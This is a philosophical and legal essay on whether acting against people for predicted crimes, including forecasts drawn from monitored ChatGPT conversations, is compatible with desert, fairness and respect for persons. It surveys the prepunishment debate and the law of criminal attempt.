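# Acting on Predicted Choices: Desert, Fairness, Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Preemption

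## What it means to act on a predicted choice

Preemption means acting against a person because of what they are predicted to do, before they do it. In everyday morality and criminal law, people answer for what they have already done. A court, for example, convicts a burglar after the burglary. Forecasting systems, some using artificial intelligence (AI), make it possible to act sooner. The ethical question is whether desert, fairness and respect for persons forbid preemption.

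Suppose a forecasting system reports to a police department that Martin Hale will probably attack his former business partner, Ruth Ames, within a week. The system based this prediction on his messages and purchases. Hale has broken no law, threatened nobody and bought no weapon, and the report doesn't establish whether he has decided to attack her. The officer who reads the report has to decide what, if anything, she may do about him.

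Hale is invented, but companies and police forces already face cases like his. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs automated systems over its users' conversations, and trained staff then judge, among other things, whether a user may commit violence, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In June 2025 the systems flagged the account of a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company banned the account and that its staff considered telling the police but decided against it. Alarmed employees had urged the company to tell the police, according to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people. Sixteen days later O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy,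 wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", and that under its revised criteria the company would now refer such an account. It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. The authorities had already dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once.

NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* describes a Florida case in which OpenAI did alert the authorities. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, told ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed two months of his chat history to the county sheriff. Deputies checked on the woman and arrested Zhou within a week. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, sending written death threats and unlawfully using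 a phone, all things he had already done, and not with the predicted killing. He pleaded guilty to every count in August.

### The range of responses

The officer with the report on Hale has options besides arresting him or ignoring the report, and they differ in how much they take from Hale.

| Response | What it takes from Hale |
|---|---|
| Offering help | Nothing he cannot refuse, though he may learn that someone has read his messages |
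| Warning him | Some peace of mind, and the belief that he is under no suspicion |
| Warning Ames | Her trust, and perhaps his reputation |
| Watching him | Privacy, for as long as it lasts |
| Restricting him | Particular liberties, such as owning a gun or entering her street |
| Detaining him | Nearly all his liberty, for a time |
| Punishing him | Liberty or money, together with a public judgment that he has done wrong |

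The order is rough. If Ames repeats a warning to Hale's clients, he could lose his livelihood, while a week of discreet surveillance might not affect him in any way he notices. A single case can also combine several of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that, under Zhou's plea agreement, the judge ordered eight years of probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two, a ban on firearms, a mental health assessment and a programme for men who batter their partners. These terms combine help, watching and restriction, although the judge imposed them after a guilty plea and not because of a forecast alone.

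OpenAI also has a graded set of responses. ChatGPT can show a user local crisis lines, and staff can ban an account, alert a teenager's parents when there are signs of acute distress, or notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. In October 2026 the company said that ChatGPT would also be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and that repeated endings might lead to a pause of the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A company cannot jail anyone, but a referral to the police gives its forecast to people who can.

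An objection to one of these responses may not apply to another. Punishing someone implies that he deserves it, so anyone who punishes Hale on Monday must explain what he has done to deserve it. A counsellor can call him without implying anything of the kind. Preventive detention, which means confining a person to prevent a future harm rather than to punish a past one, is harder to classify. It can last as long as a prison sentence and feel much the same, but the officials who order it do not claim that the person deserves it, so a critic has to object on other grounds. Much milder responses can also be unfair. If the police run the system only on people from Hale's neighbourhood, his neighbours have a grievance about the surveillance itself, even if officers never arrest any of them.

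In a review of the essay collection *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen (2013) accepted that officials may interfere with someone's liberty, and even use physical force, on the basis of a prediction when the harm is imminent and they have no alternative. But he held that the police may not detain a dangerous person if they could watch him and would probably catch him in an earlier offence before he hurt anyone.

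### What a forecast is about, and when someone acts on it

Some police forecasts are about places. A department might expect burglaries on four particular streets this weekend and send a patrol car, without predicting who will commit them. Other systems estimate a person's risk of offending, usually as a score for the chance that they will be arrested within a year or two. The score isn't tied to any particular act. The report on Hale specifies an act, a victim and a week, so it forecasts what someone will choose. Predictive policing programmes have mostly used place forecasts and risk scores, which makes their record an imperfect guide to a case like his.

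Prevention can also work without a prediction about any individual. Beyleveld and Brownsword (2019), in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling*, include digital locks among preventive measures, along with supermarket trolleys that stop when someone pushes them out of bounds. These trolleys work the same way for every shopper, so their owner doesn't need to judge any of them.

It also matters when officers act. They could act before Hale forms any intention, when he is angry and short of money and has imagined hurting Ames but not decided to. They could act after he has decided, when he has perhaps looked up where she parks. Or they could wait until he has begun, and stop him on her drive with a knife in his hand. Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, describes an arrest at this last stage. Detectives hear from a man's friends that he is plotting to murder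 his ex-wife, follow him, and seize him as he approaches her house with a gun. He is charged with attempted murder, which in much of the United States requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards the killing. Attempt is an inchoate offence, meaning that the crime is complete before the intended harm occurs.

The Tumbler Ridge decision depended on the same question of timing. Reviewers in 2025 were looking for credible and imminent planning, which is evidence of an intention that already exists. The revised criteria, as O'Leary described them, can also cover a user who never mentions a target, a means or a date, so they reach people whose intentions a reviewer can only infer. Walen points out, in a different context, that entertaining an idea differs from forming an intention. A chat log may be full of violent thoughts that its author never adopts as a plan.

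### Desert, fairness and respect for persons

Desert is what a person merits because of something about him or her, usually a past act. A judge sentencing a burglar considers what the burglar did, what he meant to do and how much harm resulted, and sets a penalty in proportion. Retributivists hold that an offender's desert justifies punishing him. On most versions of the view, desert also limits how severe the punishment may be, so the judge may not add five years merely to frighten other burglars. Zhou's guilty plea gave the court completed acts to weigh, but there are no such acts in Hale's case.

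Fairness in criminal justice concerns how the law distributes burdens and what evidence it uses to justify them. Two burglars who did the same thing should receive similar sentences, and each should hear the accusation and have a chance to answer it. The evidence should also be individualized, meaning connected to the defendant's own conduct. A fingerprint on the window frame meets this standard, but the fact that most burglars in the city are men of his age does not. Courts that require proof beyond reasonable doubt let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. A forecast about Hale may rest largely on what other people with similar records went on to do, and he can hardly offer an alibi for a crime predicted to happen in the future.

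To respect someone as a person is to treat them as an agent who can weigh reasons and answer for what they do. In a criminal trial for a completed act, the court calls on the defendant to answer, listens to his reasons and, if it convicts him, holds him responsible instead of treating his conduct as a symptom. Philosophers call this the participant stance. People take the opposite, objective stance when they manage someone as they would manage a flood risk. The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, quoted by Beyleveld and Brownsword, write that a state has a duty to protect its citizens but also a duty to treat persons as responsible moral agents, and that prevention may require it to step in before there is even reasonable suspicion. In the opening case, the officer has a duty to protect Ames and a duty to treat Hale as someone who may still decide to stay at home.

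### From "The Minority Report" to pre-crime

Much of the vocabulary comes from fiction. In Philip K. Dick's short story "The Minority Report" (1956), three mutants called "precogs" foresee crimes, and a police agency arrests the future offenders before they can act. The agency's head, John Anderton, concedes that the people he takes in have broken no law. He says his society has no major crimes but does have "a detention camp full of would-be criminals". When the precogs disagree, the police act on the majority's forecast. The title refers to a dissenting forecast, and the story leaves open the possibility of a different future.

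In Steven Spielberg's 2002 film, the forecasts become images that agents draw from the precogs' minds. Anderton, played by Tom Cruise, uses them to reach the offender in time. Both versions involve prepunishment, which means punishing a person for a predicted offence before he or she commits it. Greene corrects the usual description of the precogs as seeing the future. Since the police prevent the murder, the precogs must instead see what would happen if nobody stepped in.

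Half a century after the story, Zedner made "pre-crime" a term of criminology. It means law enforcement that targets people or acts because an offence is predicted. In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?*, Zedner (2007) contrasted a post-crime society, where crime is chiefly a harm or wrong and the authorities respond afterwards, with an emerging pre-crime society, where crime is chiefly a risk and the authorities try to prevent it. In a pre-crime society, firms also sell security for profit. In *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, McCulloch and Pickering (2009) applied the idea to counter-terrorism law, where they saw attention shifting from individual offending to identifying threats. Under Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, for example, a person who intends an act of terrorism commits an offence by doing anything to prepare for it, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

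Zedner herself allowed that her contrast oversimplifies. *Future threat*, an article on pre-crime and state terror, acknowledges that attempted murder and conspiracy to murder were already crimes before the shift she described, so criminal law did not always wait for harm. Her thesis is therefore best read as a claim about emphasis, and it leaves open whether the change is bad.

### When forecasts are wrong

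Any real system will be wrong about some people. A false positive is someone the system flags who would not have done what it predicted. Hale is a false positive if he would have spent the week quarrelling with Ames by email. The base rate is the share of a population that will do the thing predicted. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and only a tiny share of them will attack anyone in a given week, so the base rate for that prediction is very low.

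The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would do what the system predicts. In the report on Hale, "probably" means that more than half of the people about whom the system issues such reports would attack if left alone. It doesn't mean that the system finds most attackers. A system could flag nearly every future attacker and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because harmless people far outnumber attackers.

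Outsiders can seldom judge any of this from published figures. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, by its own count, but Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total doesn't show how many of the people referred would have hurt someone. Successful prevention makes this harder to find out, because no one can now observe what Zhou would have done if the deputies had stayed away.

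### The positions

On one view of Hale's case, no one can deserve punishment in advance, however reliable the forecast. Some lawyers and philosophers reply that a person who has formed an intention and begun to prepare has already made the choice that matters. Others argue that treating a person's choices as forecasts is disrespectful because it denies him the standing of someone who may decide otherwise. Critics of statistical evidence object to judging a person by what people like him have done. Defenders of preventive measures maintain that stopping a harm doesn't require desert, as long as nobody presents it as punishment. The most demanding position is that anyone who can reliably foresee an attack ought to intervene. All these positions involve a deeper dispute about whether desert, fairness and respect would constrain a predictor that was hardly ever wrong, or whether they suit only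 people who cannot see far ahead.

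## The view that no one can deserve punishment in advance

Suppose the forecast about Hale is certain to be right, and a court sentences him on Monday for an attack he will make on Thursday. A retributivist can still object that Hale has attacked nobody by Monday, so he doesn't yet deserve punishment and the court is punishing an innocent man.

A court may punish someone for a crime only if he deserves it, and he deserves it only if he committed the crime. No one has yet committed a future crime, so no court may punish anyone for one. According to Shatsky's *Why Compatibilists cannot resist Prepunishment* (2013), the philosopher Michael Robinson set out this argument in 2010 and added another that doesn't mention desert. Punishing a person for a crime partly means treating him as having committed it, which is fitting only if he has. Robinson compared the case with ownership. If Jones is certain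 to sell his house next year and then refuse to leave, he will be a trespasser then, but he owns the house now, so the future buyer may not throw him out today.

Shatsky replies that it can be fitting to treat a friend according to a future fact, such as by treating her as someone who is going to die. But that differs from treating her as dead, and Shatsky admits that nobody may bury her yet. Likewise, a court could treat Hale as a man who will attack Ames without treating him as a man who already has.

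The view rests on the general principle that a person cannot deserve something at one time because of what he does or suffers at a later time. Kaiserman states this principle in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, and Joel Feinberg, David Miller and James Rachels have all endorsed it. Most people assume it without argument.

### Algy's speeding ticket

Christopher New challenged the principle in "Time and Punishment" (1992). In *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, Tomlin (2015) quotes the case that started the debate. Algy is going to break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning on a remote stretch of road in Alaska, where radar will record it. Both he and Ben, a traffic policeman, know this. Algy radios Ben to say that he will pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket before the offence, but will leave the country and pay nothing if Ben waits.

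In Futility Closet's retelling, *Speeding Indeed* (2025), Ben then writes out the ticket with the next day's date and takes it to Algy's house, where Algy's wife gives him a cheque that he cashes at once. The next morning Algy speeds exactly as he had promised. New suggested that if the example works, "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" may keep people from punishing in advance. That would mean courts wait because they can't know the future well enough, and that waiting has no moral importance of its own.

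New aimed this argument mainly at retributivists, who want offenders punished for what they do. If Ben waits, Algy speeds and goes unpunished, which a retributivist should like least. According to Lake's *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (2010), New thought that the intuition against punishing the innocent is really an intuition against punishing people for crimes they never commit, and Algy does commit his. Ben is also punishing Algy for the speeding, not for his intention to speed. Lake adds that the argument would work equally well if Algy had not yet formed the intention, as long as Ben knew what he would do.

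The story could mislead because Algy agrees to the ticket, which criminals seldom do, and because a fine paid in advance looks rather like a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman therefore changes the case so that Ben arrests Algy against his will and imprisons him for a night, and Algy speeds after his release. Ben also knows that he will have no chance to punish Algy justifiably later, perhaps because Algy will have diplomatic immunity by then.

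### What "innocent" means

New had already noticed that the charge of punishing the innocent depends on the meaning of "innocent", and Kaiserman separates three senses. A person might be innocent of a crime because he has never committed it and never will. Algy isn't innocent in this sense, because he is about to speed. A person might also be innocent because nothing in his present state of mind is blameworthy. Algy isn't innocent in this sense either, because he intends to speed. This sense would also count a robber as innocent if he had completely reformed since his robbery. Finally, a person might be innocent simply because he has not committed the crime yet.

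Algy is innocent in that last sense, as is anyone else a court might prepunish. But New was asking why "not yet" should matter. Critics who reply that Algy has not yet offended are restating the view New wanted them to defend, so Kaiserman concludes that the objection begs the question.

A retributivist might answer that every theory of desert must take some claim as basic, and that backward-looking desert is as good a starting point as any. Kaiserman draws on the philosopher Fred Feldman for cases that seem to contradict the principle that people can deserve things only for what has already happened. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve honour before he leaves. Perhaps he deserves it for volunteering, but many people would feel that he never deserved it if he backed out at the last minute. Similarly, a security guard may apologise to a visitor before searching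 her bag, as though the coming search already entitles her to an apology.

Neither example is much like a prison sentence. New used a similar example, in which the Japanese government gives kamikaze pilots military honours before they fly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) objects that people may reasonably demand more before they punish than before they reward, because punishment does harm. The examples count against a principle that covers every kind of desert. A retributivist can keep the principle for punishment alone, but must then explain why punishment is special.

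Some theories of retributive justice are incompatible with the principle. On what the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls the whole life view, justice requires that the good and bad in a person's life match his virtue and vice over his lifetime. A year in prison therefore counts the same whether he serves it before or after the crime.

Tomlin shows that retributivists who accept prepunishment may mean different things by it. Some think that Hale already deserves punishment on Monday because he will later carry out an attack. Others think that he deserves nothing until Thursday, and that a court which punishes him on Monday creates an injustice that his crime then cancels. Tomlin compares this to a sale in which the customer pays before the goods arrive. Anyone who takes this second view concedes the critic's main point, that the court is punishing a man who doesn't deserve it. They can reply that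 waiting may be worse, since in New's case Algy would never be punished. Treating prepunishment as a debt settled early also seems to imply that someone who has served his sentence in advance is owed his crime. Tomlin replies that treating punishment as a debt causes the same problem after a crime, because a burglar who serves his time has not shown that he was entitled to burgle.

Retributivists who think Hale already deserves punishment face a different difficulty. If justice should come as soon as possible, they ought to prefer punishing him in advance, as early as they can, even when the court could easily wait.

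In *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* (1997), Daniel Statman discussed moral luck, the idea that factors outside a person's control can affect how much blame he deserves. For example, two men may have equally murderous characters, but one may never meet anyone who provokes him. Statman argued that New's view makes sense if this kind of luck makes no difference to blame, but that it then does not go far enough, because a bad character would deserve blame even before the person had formed any wrongful intention. He also examined a Talmudic idea that people might punish a child who has not yet sinned, to save him from sinning later. Tomlin doubts that punishing character is prepunishment, because the court would be punishing a man for what he is like now and using his future crime only as evidence. It would have the same reason to punish the man who is never provoked.

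Few people would apply the argument to young children. The philosopher John Williams points out that it would be repugnant to punish a baby for the crimes it will commit as an adult. Kaiserman agrees, but he doesn't think this is because the crimes are in the future. He says it would be just as repugnant to punish an old man who remembers nothing of his crimes and can no longer feel remorse.

### The window of moral opportunity

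Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, replied to New in "The Time to Punish" (1994). He granted that prepunishment might be useful and that officials might be able to prove a future crime beyond reasonable doubt. He objected that prepunishment fails to respect the offender as someone who can still choose well. Until he speeds, Algy has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he may still decide to keep to the speed limit.

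New replied in "Punishing Times" (1995) that if Ben knows Algy won't change his mind, waiting for him to do so is an empty gesture. New argued that Ben doesn't deny that Algy can choose, and takes account of how he will choose. Algy has announced his plan, and New suggested that Ben respects him more by taking him at his word than by hoping for weakness of will. Philosophical Disquisitions finds some force in this suggestion. New also pointed out that courts punish companies, which aren't persons in the ordinary sense, so respect for persons can't be a condition of all punishment. But this does little to justify prepunishing Algy, who is a person.

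Kaiserman asks in what sense Algy "can" still refrain from speeding. He borrows David Lewis's idea that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and that speakers hold different facts fixed on different occasions. Algy can keep to the limit given only his driving skills and the state of his car, but not given the fact that he will speed.

He then supposes that Algy owns a time machine that he will never use. In the looser sense, Algy can go back and burn his car, so that his past speeding never happened. No one would say that this ability makes it wrong to punish him for that speeding. Kaiserman therefore asks why the ability to avoid a future crime should protect Algy if everyone knows he won't use it.

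The parallel shows that an unused ability to escape a crime cannot by itself make punishment wrong, but the two cases may still differ in a way that matters. The Algy with the time machine has already acted on his choice and could now only undo it, while the Algy of New's story has yet to act. A retributivist can hold that people deserve punishment only for choices they have carried out. Kaiserman has shown that this claim needs a defence, but he has not refuted it. When Ben is merely confident, Smilansky's objection still applies in full, because Algy may really change his mind. Kaiserman accepts that in such cases it can make sense to give a person the chance to do so.

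### Smilansky's argument against compatibilism

Thirteen years later, Smilansky used the problem against compatibilists, who believe that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argued that compatibilists have no principled way to resist the temptation to prepunish. Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, sets out his reasoning. Suppose that determinism is true and that officials who can predict everything know a woman will commit a crime in a week. According to compatibilists, she will commit it freely, so she will be responsible and liable to punishment. The officials have no reason to wait for her to change her mind, since they know she won't. Yet it is common sense that they should wait. Smilansky concluded that determinism makes a large difference to morality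 in this case, although compatibilists usually claim that it makes none.

Beebee replies that the trouble comes from prediction, not determinism. If nothing determined what people choose, but the police had a cheap and reliable time machine, an officer could travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime, then come back and punish him in advance. The officer would know that Smith was going to commit the crime, although Smith could still decide not to. So people who reject determinism face the same question.

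Lake reaches the same conclusion without a time machine. Some philosophers who think that free will requires indeterminism, such as Robert Kane, hold that only a few choices are undetermined, and that these form a person's character, from which much of their later behaviour follows. If speeding has become part of Algy's character, Kane too would call tomorrow's offence both determined and free. *Free Will and Preactions* (2009), by Wiśniewski, resists Beebee's example by denying that there is any definite future for the officer to visit. This reply defends the opponent of determinism, but only by relying on a disputed theory of time.

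Beebee also doubts that common sense is firmly against prepunishment. She thinks many people support the laws against conspiracy to murder and preparing terrorism mainly because they prevent murders, and less because they punish intentions. According to Shatsky, Smilansky replied that a court holds a conspirator responsible for the conspiracy, not for the killing that would have followed, so a conviction for conspiracy is not prepunishment in his sense.

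Stephen Kearns replied more bluntly that prepunishment is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody", according to Smilansky's *Prepunishment for compatibilists* (2008). One of his reasons was that the punishment might cause the crime. In Kaiserman's example, Jim locks up Rosie for a future assault, and she is so angry on her release that she assaults him. Smilansky responded by narrowing his claim to offenders who already fully intend the crime and will commit it whether or not anyone prepunishes them. Kearns doubted that even a perfect predictor would know so much about what would happen otherwise. Kaiserman thinks such knowledge is ordinary, since we all know that the sun will rise whether or not we eat a banana.

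Wringe (2012), in *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, instead explains the intuition through a communicative theory of punishment. On this theory, a court punishes partly to tell the offender that he has done wrong, in the hope that he will come to see it. Before the crime, there is no completed wrong to tell him about. Wringe argues that this account supports the intuition whether or not determinism is true, so compatibilists can use it. If the communicative theory is a form of retributivism, as the legal philosopher Antony Duff suggests, it also answers New's challenge.

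Kaiserman objects that a person can regret what he is about to do, or at least feel something very like regret. It is harder to say whether such regret could be sincere in someone who goes on to commit the crime. Kaiserman imagines that Algy meets victims of road accidents while he is being held for his future speeding. Algy comes to see that speeding is wrong, but he knows he will do it anyway one day when he is late, and he is sorry. This is quite believable of a weak-willed driver but harder to accept of Hale. If a court persuaded Hale that attacking Ames would be wrong, the natural next step would be to warn him not to do it. To sentence him instead, the court would have to assume that its own message would fail.

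### Would prepunishment deter?

Many people justify punishment at least partly by its power to deter. They might object that a man whom the state has punished in advance for a theft may as well steal. Kaiserman replies that punishment never deters the crime that it punishes. Someone imprisoned after a theft was not deterred from that theft, and the hope is to prevent other thefts.

A better objection is that a would-be murderer with his finger on the trigger can reason that anyone who was going to punish him in advance would have done it by now. To see how much this matters, Kaiserman sorts murderers into four groups. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

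| | The state can punish them afterwards | The state cannot punish them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The state can punish them in advance** | p1 = 20% | p2 = 20% (Algy's group) |
| **The state cannot punish them in advance** | p3 = 30% | p4 = 30% |

Someone who doesn't know his own group can treat these shares as his chances of belonging to each. If the state punishes only after the crime, his chance of punishment is p1 + p3, or 50 per cent. If it also prepunishes everyone in Algy's group, the chance rises to p1 + p2 + p3, or 70 per cent. The man with his finger on the trigger knows that he isn't in Algy's group, because nobody has punished him. His chance is now (p1 + p3) / (p1 + p3 + p4), or 62.5 per cent. That is lower than 70 but higher than 50, so the policy does deter him.

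But a letter would deter him just as well. Suppose the police openly write to everyone in Algy's group, telling them that they will commit a crime and that nobody will be able to punish them for it afterwards. A man on the verge of murder who has received no letter can work out the same 62.5 per cent. Those who receive letters learn that they are safe from punishment, but the police already knew that they would offend. Prepunishment therefore inflicts suffering for a deterrent effect that letters could achieve.

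Kaiserman thinks deterrence can still justify prepunishment through its influence on people who are not close to committing a crime. The 70 per cent figure gives them a stronger reason to avoid criminal friends and not to hold grudges, and gives parents and teachers a stronger reason to guide children. This argument assumes that people estimate their chances and revise them correctly, and his model does not estimate how large the effects would be among real people.

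Greene (2021), in *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, thinks that philosophers have worried far too little about deterrence. Nearly everyone had assumed that prepunishment posed little problem for consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results. Greene imagines a company, MegaTech, that lets employees take their own pay from the vault on Fridays. Each Monday it predicts who would steal and fires them. An employee alone in the vault on Friday knows that he was not fired on Monday, so he can take extra money without risk. The predictors foresee that he would do this and fire him on Monday, although he protests that he had no plan to steal and would never have risked punishment.

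Greene describes some people as grudgingly compliant, meaning that they obey the law only because they fear punishment. If a state relied on prepunishment alone, they would have nothing to fear when deciding whether to commit a crime, and the state would convict them along with the determined criminals. They could avoid this only by changing what they want or by restricting their own options in advance. Greene's John, who would murder his former wife if he had a gun and could get away with it, might decide never to buy a gun. That helps him only if officials must wait until he has bought one before acting on a prediction. Greene therefore recommends a rule like the "substantial step" requirement in the law of attempt.

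Mixed systems can have the same defect. Suppose that MegaTech catches 80 per cent of would-be thieves in advance and 10 per cent of the rest afterwards. It punishes 82 per cent of them overall, yet an employee already in the vault faces only a 10 per cent risk of punishment. If it instead catches 10 per cent in advance and 80 per cent of the rest afterwards, the total is the same, but the employee in the vault faces an 80 per cent risk and has good reason not to steal. Greene allows that preventing enough harm might outweigh the loss of deterrence. Kaiserman largely avoids the problem because he would prepunish only people whom the state could not punish later, so everyone else would still face the ordinary threat of punishment.

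### Duties to repair a wrong

Punishing one person to deter others uses him as a means, which is usually wrong. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros argues that such punishment doesn't wrong someone who has a duty to endure it. On his view, people who commit serious wrongs acquire a duty to make up for them, which can include enduring punishment that protects others from similar wrongs. A critic of prepunishment can object to New that Algy will acquire this duty only when he speeds, and that until then his only duty is not to speed.

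Kaiserman agrees that the duty arises only after the wrong, but denies that other people have to wait for it. Suppose one man is about to punch a victim, who can escape only by pulling a second man into the way of the blow. The victim may not do this to a bystander. But suppose the second man is a mafia enforcer who the victim knows will punch him tomorrow. Kaiserman thinks the victim may then use the enforcer as a shield, even if the enforcer does not yet intend to punch him. Many people may agree, but unlike a judge who sentences Algy, the victim is defending himself.

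Contract law offers a parallel in anticipatory breach. In many jurisdictions, if a supplier makes it clear that it won't deliver goods next month, the buyer can sue for damages now. Kaiserman reads this as making the supplier pay early for a wrong it hasn't yet committed. Judges disagree about the basis of the rule. Some hold that announcing a refusal to perform is already a breach, in which case the supplier is paying for something it has done. Even on Kaiserman's reading, damages compensate for a loss and carry no public judgment that the supplier is a criminal. The parallel therefore supports collecting Algy's money early more than it supports condemning him.

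### The crime still happens

In New's story Algy pays his fine and then speeds. Kaiserman regards the speeding as essential, because if Ben prevented it there would be no crime to punish. Smilansky, Beebee and Greene use "prepunishment" more broadly, to include cases in which the punishment stops the crime. Kaiserman defends only the narrower practice, and only where officials know beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen and that they will have no chance to punish it justifiably afterwards. He expects such cases to be rare.

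They are rarer still for serious crimes. Ben cannot know that Algy will speed until he has decided not to stop him. That decision can be reasonable for speeding, because Algy will speed as soon as he is free, and Ben could prevent it only by locking him up for life or watching him day and night, which would be out of all proportion to the danger. The officer with the report on Hale can't reason this way. If she let the attack go ahead so that a court could sentence Hale for it beforehand, she would be abandoning Ames. If she stops Hale, there will be no attack for him to deserve punishment for, and she will need some other justification for whatever she does to him.

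## When a person has already chosen: intention, preparation and attempt

Criminal law offers one such justification. If the officer waits until Hale is on Ames's drive with a knife in his hand and then stops him, a court can convict Hale of attempted murder even though Ames is unhurt. Someone who thinks that nobody deserves punishment for a future choice can accept this conviction, as long as Hale has already made the choice that matters. But people disagree about whether he makes it when he decides to attack her, when he starts to prepare, or only when he raises the knife.

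### The test for attempt

Many American states take their law of attempt from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute. Under the Code, an attempt requires intention plus a "substantial step" toward the crime. Examples of such a step include lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for or following her, and possessing materials for the crime that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances.

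Courts had traditionally asked how much the defendant still had to do, but the Model Penal Code shifted attention to what he had already done, according to the treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*. The Code's premise is that anyone who purposely takes a substantial step toward a crime is dangerous enough for the state to intervene, even if the crime is not imminent.

A person who has taken a substantial step can still escape conviction by giving up. He has to show that he probably abandoned the crime or prevented it, in circumstances that reveal a "complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". Hale has this defence if he turns back at Ames's gate because he is horrified by what he is about to do, but not if he turns back because he sees a police car. In *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment* (2013), Brink counted twenty-six American jurisdictions that allowed the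 defence.

### Greene's two stories

Greene argues that courts may already prepunish people through the law of attempt. In a story he calls Science Fiction, precogs report that John is plotting to murder his former wife, Joan, and will do it soon unless the police intervene. Agents arrest him at his apartment and jail him for "future murder". Greene compares this with Real World, his case in which detectives arrest the armed man outside his ex-wife's house and the charge is attempted murder.

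Greene thinks the most obvious differences between the stories are morally irrelevant. The evidence comes from mutants in one story and from friends and detectives in the other, but only its quality matters. The name of the crime also differs, but "future murder" would be better called "counterfactual murder", meaning a murder that John would have committed if nobody had stopped him. Both the agents and the detectives believe he would have committed it.

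The stories also differ in what John has done by the time of his arrest. In Science Fiction he is at home, while in Real World he has driven to Joan's house with a gun. Whether this matters depends on what a court is punishing when it convicts someone of an attempt.

### Two readings of attempt

On the counterfactual reading, a court punishes John for what he would have done if the police had left him alone. His intention and his drive to Joan's house are evidence of that, because people often do what they intend, especially once they have started. Beebee had suggested something similar about conspiracy and terrorism offences, where prosecutors learn from intentions and preparations what would otherwise happen. On the actual reading, the crime is driving to Joan's house with the intention of killing her, and John is guilty of it whether or not he would have gone through with the killing.

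The two readings give different reasons for acquitting Hale if he turns back in horror at the gate. On the counterfactual reading, his change of heart shows that he would not have attacked Ames, so there is nothing to punish. Turning back because he saw a police car would not acquit him, since he would have gone ahead if nothing unexpected had stopped him. On the actual reading, Hale did wrong as soon as he took a substantial step, but punishing him is no longer appropriate. A supporter of this reading might say that punishment should make an offender see that he did wrong, and that Hale already sees it. But a burglar who feels remorse the day after his burglary may see it too, and he gets at most a lighter sentence.

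Greene finds other signs of the counterfactual reading in the law. In most jurisdictions, prosecutors can charge people with both a conspiracy and the crime they conspired to commit, but they never charge an attempt on top of the completed crime. The Code also generally grades an attempt as seriously as the completed offence, which makes more sense if a court is punishing the offence that would have followed. However, as Brink notes, the Code makes an exception for the gravest felonies, so it grades attempted murder, Greene's own example, below murder.

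Some courts use other tests. Under the probable-desistance test, a court asks whether the defendant had gone so far that he would probably have finished the crime if uninterrupted, which fits the counterfactual reading. Under the res ipsa loquitur test (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), it asks about his actual state of mind, specifically whether he had any purpose except the crime when he stopped.

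Judge Posner drew on both ideas in his opinion for an American appeals court in *United States v. Gladish* (2008). Gladish, who was 35, had solicited sex in an online chat room from a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl. The agent agreed, but they never arranged a time or place. The court ordered his acquittal on the charge of attempting to entice a minor. Posner wrote that a defendant must do something that makes it reasonably clear he would have completed the crime if nothing had interrupted him. Booking a hotel room or buying a bus ticket could be enough. He added that the trial judge should have let a psychologist testify that Gladish was unlikely to act on his intention. This testimony would have been a forecast in Gladish's favour, and it would matter little if an attempt consisted only of an intention and a step towards the crime.

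Posner's reasoning suggests a mixture of the two readings, and Greene describes two forms it could take. A court might punish a defendant for the step he took, but only if he would have completed the crime, or for the crime he would have committed, but only if he took a step. Both forms lead to the same verdicts, so Greene accepts that the statutes can hardly show which is right. He claims only that the counterfactual reading sometimes fits best, and that when it does, prepunishment already exists.

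Even so, both mixtures require a step, and the agents who arrest John at his apartment don't wait for one. Greene makes a good case that ordinary courts sometimes share the agents' reason for punishing John, but he doesn't show that those courts would convict him on a forecast alone.

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan agree with Greene that current law punishes people for what they would have done, but think it should stop. According to Greene, they argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that courts should never punish an intention or a step that does not itself put another person at risk.

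### Yaffe on commitment

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, in *Attempts* (2010), also defines an attempt partly by what a person would do. As Brink explains it, someone attempts a crime when he intends to commit it and the intention guides his conduct. The intention guides his conduct if he would complete the crime given the ability and opportunity, provided he did not bungle it or change his mind.

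Because this test sets aside any change of mind, turning back later can't undo the attempt, so Yaffe rejects the abandonment defence. He discusses a suicide bomber who turns back near her target when she sees the children she would kill. He considers her guilty of an attempt, though the judge may give her a lighter sentence for turning back.

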